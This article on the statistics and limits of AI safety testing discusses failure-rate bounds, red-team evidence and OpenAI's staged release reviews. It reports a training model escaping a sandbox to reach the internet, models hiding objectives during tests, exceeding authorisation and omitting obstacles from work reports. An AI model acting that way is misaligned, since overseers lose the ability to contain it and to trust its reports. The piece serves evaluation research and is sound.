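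Averaging within one suite can hide just as much. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity. They also suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Requests for sexual content were also far more common in real conversations, so the difference in expected failures is about 800-fold. (The 800 comes from applying their formula to their figures, because two results in their table don't match the formula.) Severity matters as well as frequency, because one bad reply about self-harm may do more damage than hundreds involving sexual content.

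The pharmacy chain should therefore set a separate requirement for each kind of evidence. The held-out result falls short of the required 98% pass rate, and either workflow failure could seriously injure someone. Any one of these problems is reason enough not to launch. The chain could still let a few pharmacists use the model, with the label form switched off, if they check every answer themselves.

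Success in that trial wouldn't justify giving the app to customers. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of systems in which several AI agents interact, concludes that the test procedure can be reused for a new deployment, but not the numbers from the old one. It recommends running the procedure again whenever the model, its instructions or the rules around it change. Replacing a pharmacist with a customer is at least as big a change, so it would also call for new tests.

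### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the next version answers 3,000 new held-out questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. If the app handles ten million conversations, the clean result is compatible with up to 10,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but this test can't show that.

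If the grader catches only 80% of unsafe replies, the limit rises to 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), which is 0.125%, or 12,500 failures. Related questions also raise the limit, even with a perfect grader. If the 3,000 questions are ten wordings each of 300 situations, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 545 independent questions. The limit is then roughly 0.55%, or 55,000 failures.

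The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 5% of the app's conversations are in Polish and the suite has no Polish questions. The clean result limits failures in the other 95% of conversations, but the test can't rule out that the model fails every Polish one. The overall limit is then about 5.1%, or 510,000 failures. Adding a few hundred Polish questions would change this limit far more than adding another 3,000 English ones.

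Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical, the harmful prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that this shows only that the prompts differ from ordinary use. They might still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

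### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, argues that safety tests do provide evidence, but that the amount depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The argument compares two possible models, one with harm rate p and a safer one with half that rate. A clean result is more likely from the safer model, so it should shift a reader's odds towards safety by a factor of

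[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, raises the odds of safety by a factor of about 14 at a harm rate of 1%, but only 1.3 at 0.1%. A tenfold increase takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from a test that size wouldn't double the odds of safety, so developers would need other kinds of evidence.

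These numbers depend on the models being compared. If the safer model had a tenth of the other model's harm rate instead of half, detecting the difference at a 1% harm rate would take only about 255 prompts. Kaur also assumed the harm rates, and says that published estimates for leading models are sparse. The broad conclusion is more reliable than the exact figures, because the number of prompts needed always grows about tenfold when the harm becomes ten times rarer.

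Kaur also claims, more surprisingly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At a 1% harm rate with 520 prompts, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much information. Both results point towards the safer model, because it should fail two or three of those prompts and the riskier one about five. The claim therefore doesn't mean that a clean test can cancel out a known fault. If the one failure was a reply telling a customer to take methotrexate every day, the chain has to fix it whatever the other 519 replies were like.

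For adaptive tests and red teams, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the tester breaks unsafe models than acceptable ones, so a high attack success rate alone isn't enough to judge a tester. Suppose a tester breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that tester fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the tester instead breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, the same failure raises the odds by only half.

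The pharmacy chain could therefore try its simulated customer on a model it has trained to give in, and on one that pharmacists already consider acceptable. If the acceptable model also gives in on 25% of the goals, a result of 26% is weak evidence against the new model. Kaur concedes that it is hard to estimate how often a tester gets acceptable models to give in. To make that estimate, the chain has to decide which models are acceptable before it has a test it can trust.

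### Faults that a model might hide

Kaur's calculations deal with rare harms, while Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider hidden ones in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that tests of behaviour can support limited claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability or how often it shows a particular bias. But they argue that such tests can't verify that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues without revealing it. A model that hides its objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model that never had one.

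In Kaur's terms, the tester's success rate is zero against both models, so a clean result doesn't change the odds. But this assumes that the model hides its objective perfectly. A model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use, or makes mistakes under pressure, will eventually reveal its objective. Clean results on many varied tests can therefore lower the odds of a hidden objective, though how much depends on how well the model hides it, which nobody knows.

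Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and structured arguments. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails. They want developers to add evidence from inside the model, for example from probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flagged replies would be honest.

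They think the strongest objection is instead that internal evidence might prove as fragile as behavioural evidence. A developer could train a model to score well on a probe without making it safer. They would therefore require agreement between three methods: a probe, an experiment that switches off parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They say governments should ask developers to prove less if outsiders can't reproduce such results.

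This matters little to the pharmacy chain, which mainly needs to know whether its app asks for a child's weight before giving a dose, and a test can check that directly. It matters much more to companies whose agents work on their own for days with access to important systems.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company decides whether to release a model. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. The model needs a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage.

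The evidence and safeguards that matter most change as a model moves from training to wider access. During training, OpenAI is less sure that the model will behave as intended, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and systems, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around it. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the sandboxes or reach the internet. This is an adaptive test of the containment, and a good result doesn't show how the model would behave outside it.

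The containment has already failed once since OpenAI strengthened it over the summer. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training used a configuration fault on 20 September to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low.

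A board committee oversees the reviews, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may take part in them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can accept or reject them, so the group can't block a release by itself.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Jain also said the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task got difficult. OpenAI evidently didn't let that improvement make up for the two faults.

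Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, because OpenAI gave no scores or pass marks with its decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds like one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra back, yet OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November, which makes the earlier shortfall harder to judge. The newer models may have done better than GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have judged the fault less serious this time.

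OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the stages which test results come from suites that developers could tune against, how many times they ran the held-out suites, or what result a model needs to advance. It also doesn't say what human red teams found or how much their findings counted. The company publishes far more in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on fixed jailbreak tests, multi-turn attacks, simulated users in distress, and evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. But the headings group the tests by topic and format, so a reader can't tell from them which suites the developers had seen.

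OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports results from adaptive, automated attacks designed to recover a model's private reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy. The average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. To judge how well the new safeguards would resist a different attacker, a reader would need to know how many attempts the attacks were allowed and whether OpenAI had used the same attacks to develop the safeguards.

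Outside assessors may fill some of these gaps. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by assessing four claims:

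1. Training didn't reward such behaviour.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming don't produce it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second claim has the weakness that Seth and Sankarapu describe, since a model might hide its behaviour during tests. The other three claims use evidence from outside those tests, so Apollo could find a problem even if no evaluation showed one.

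thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but complains that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.
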